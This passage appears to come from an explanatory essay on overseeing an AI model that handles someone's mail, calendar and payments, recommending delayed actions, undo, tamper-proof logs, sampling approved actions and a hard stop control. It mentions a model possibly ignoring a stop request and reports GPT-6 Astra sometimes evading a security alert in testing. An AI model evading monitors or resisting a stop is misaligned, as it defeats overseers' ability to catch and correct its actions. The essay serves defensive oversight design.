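Some bad actions will pass every reviewer, including Ruth. The simplest protection is to delay actions after they are approved. The mail service could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and the bank could release the day's payments at four o'clock. This gives Ruth time to notice an odd recipient, or a supplier time to withdraw an invoice. It also sacrifices some of the speed that Schneier and Raghavan weigh against security. A delay helps only if someone checks the queue or new information arrives.

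Undo reduces the number of prompts, because Ruth doesn't need to approve actions she can easily reverse. Deleted mail can stay in a folder for 30 days, and the calendar can keep earlier versions of each entry. The assistant must not be able to empty the folder or erase the versions. Similarly, before auto mode runs a command that could discard a programmer's unsaved work, it shows the reviewer what would be lost. Sent emails and completed payments can't be reliably undone, so delay matters most for them.

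A log lets Ruth find out what happened. For each action, it should record the exact tool call, the request it belonged to, the reviewer's decision and reason, any approval she gave, and the result. The harness or the outside service should write the log, and the assistant should not be able to change it. The reviewer's reasons are easy to leave out, and they are hard to recover later. When Yang and colleagues examined 17 mistakes by Codex's reviewer, they couldn't explain 10 of them because the complete reasons had not been saved.

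Ruth should read some of the approved actions as well as the blocked ones, since any bad action the reviewer missed will be among the approvals. If five of 1,000 approved actions were bad, a random sample of 20 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. She would do better to read every payment, every message to a new recipient and every deletion, and to sample the rest.

A person must be able to stop the assistant. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. The stop control should make the harness refuse further tool calls and cancel any pending actions. Sending the model a message asking it to stop is less reliable, because the model might not comply. The harness can also stop the assistant automatically after repeatedly blocking its actions, which is useful at night when nobody may be watching.

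OpenAI adds monitoring that alerts people who can halt the work. When tested on whether it could avoid triggering an urgent alert to the security team, GPT-6 Astra sometimes succeeded, so Ruth shouldn't count on a supplier's monitoring to notice a problem before she does. If she spots a strange payment in the queue at half past three, she can stop the assistant and cancel the payment before the bank releases it at four.
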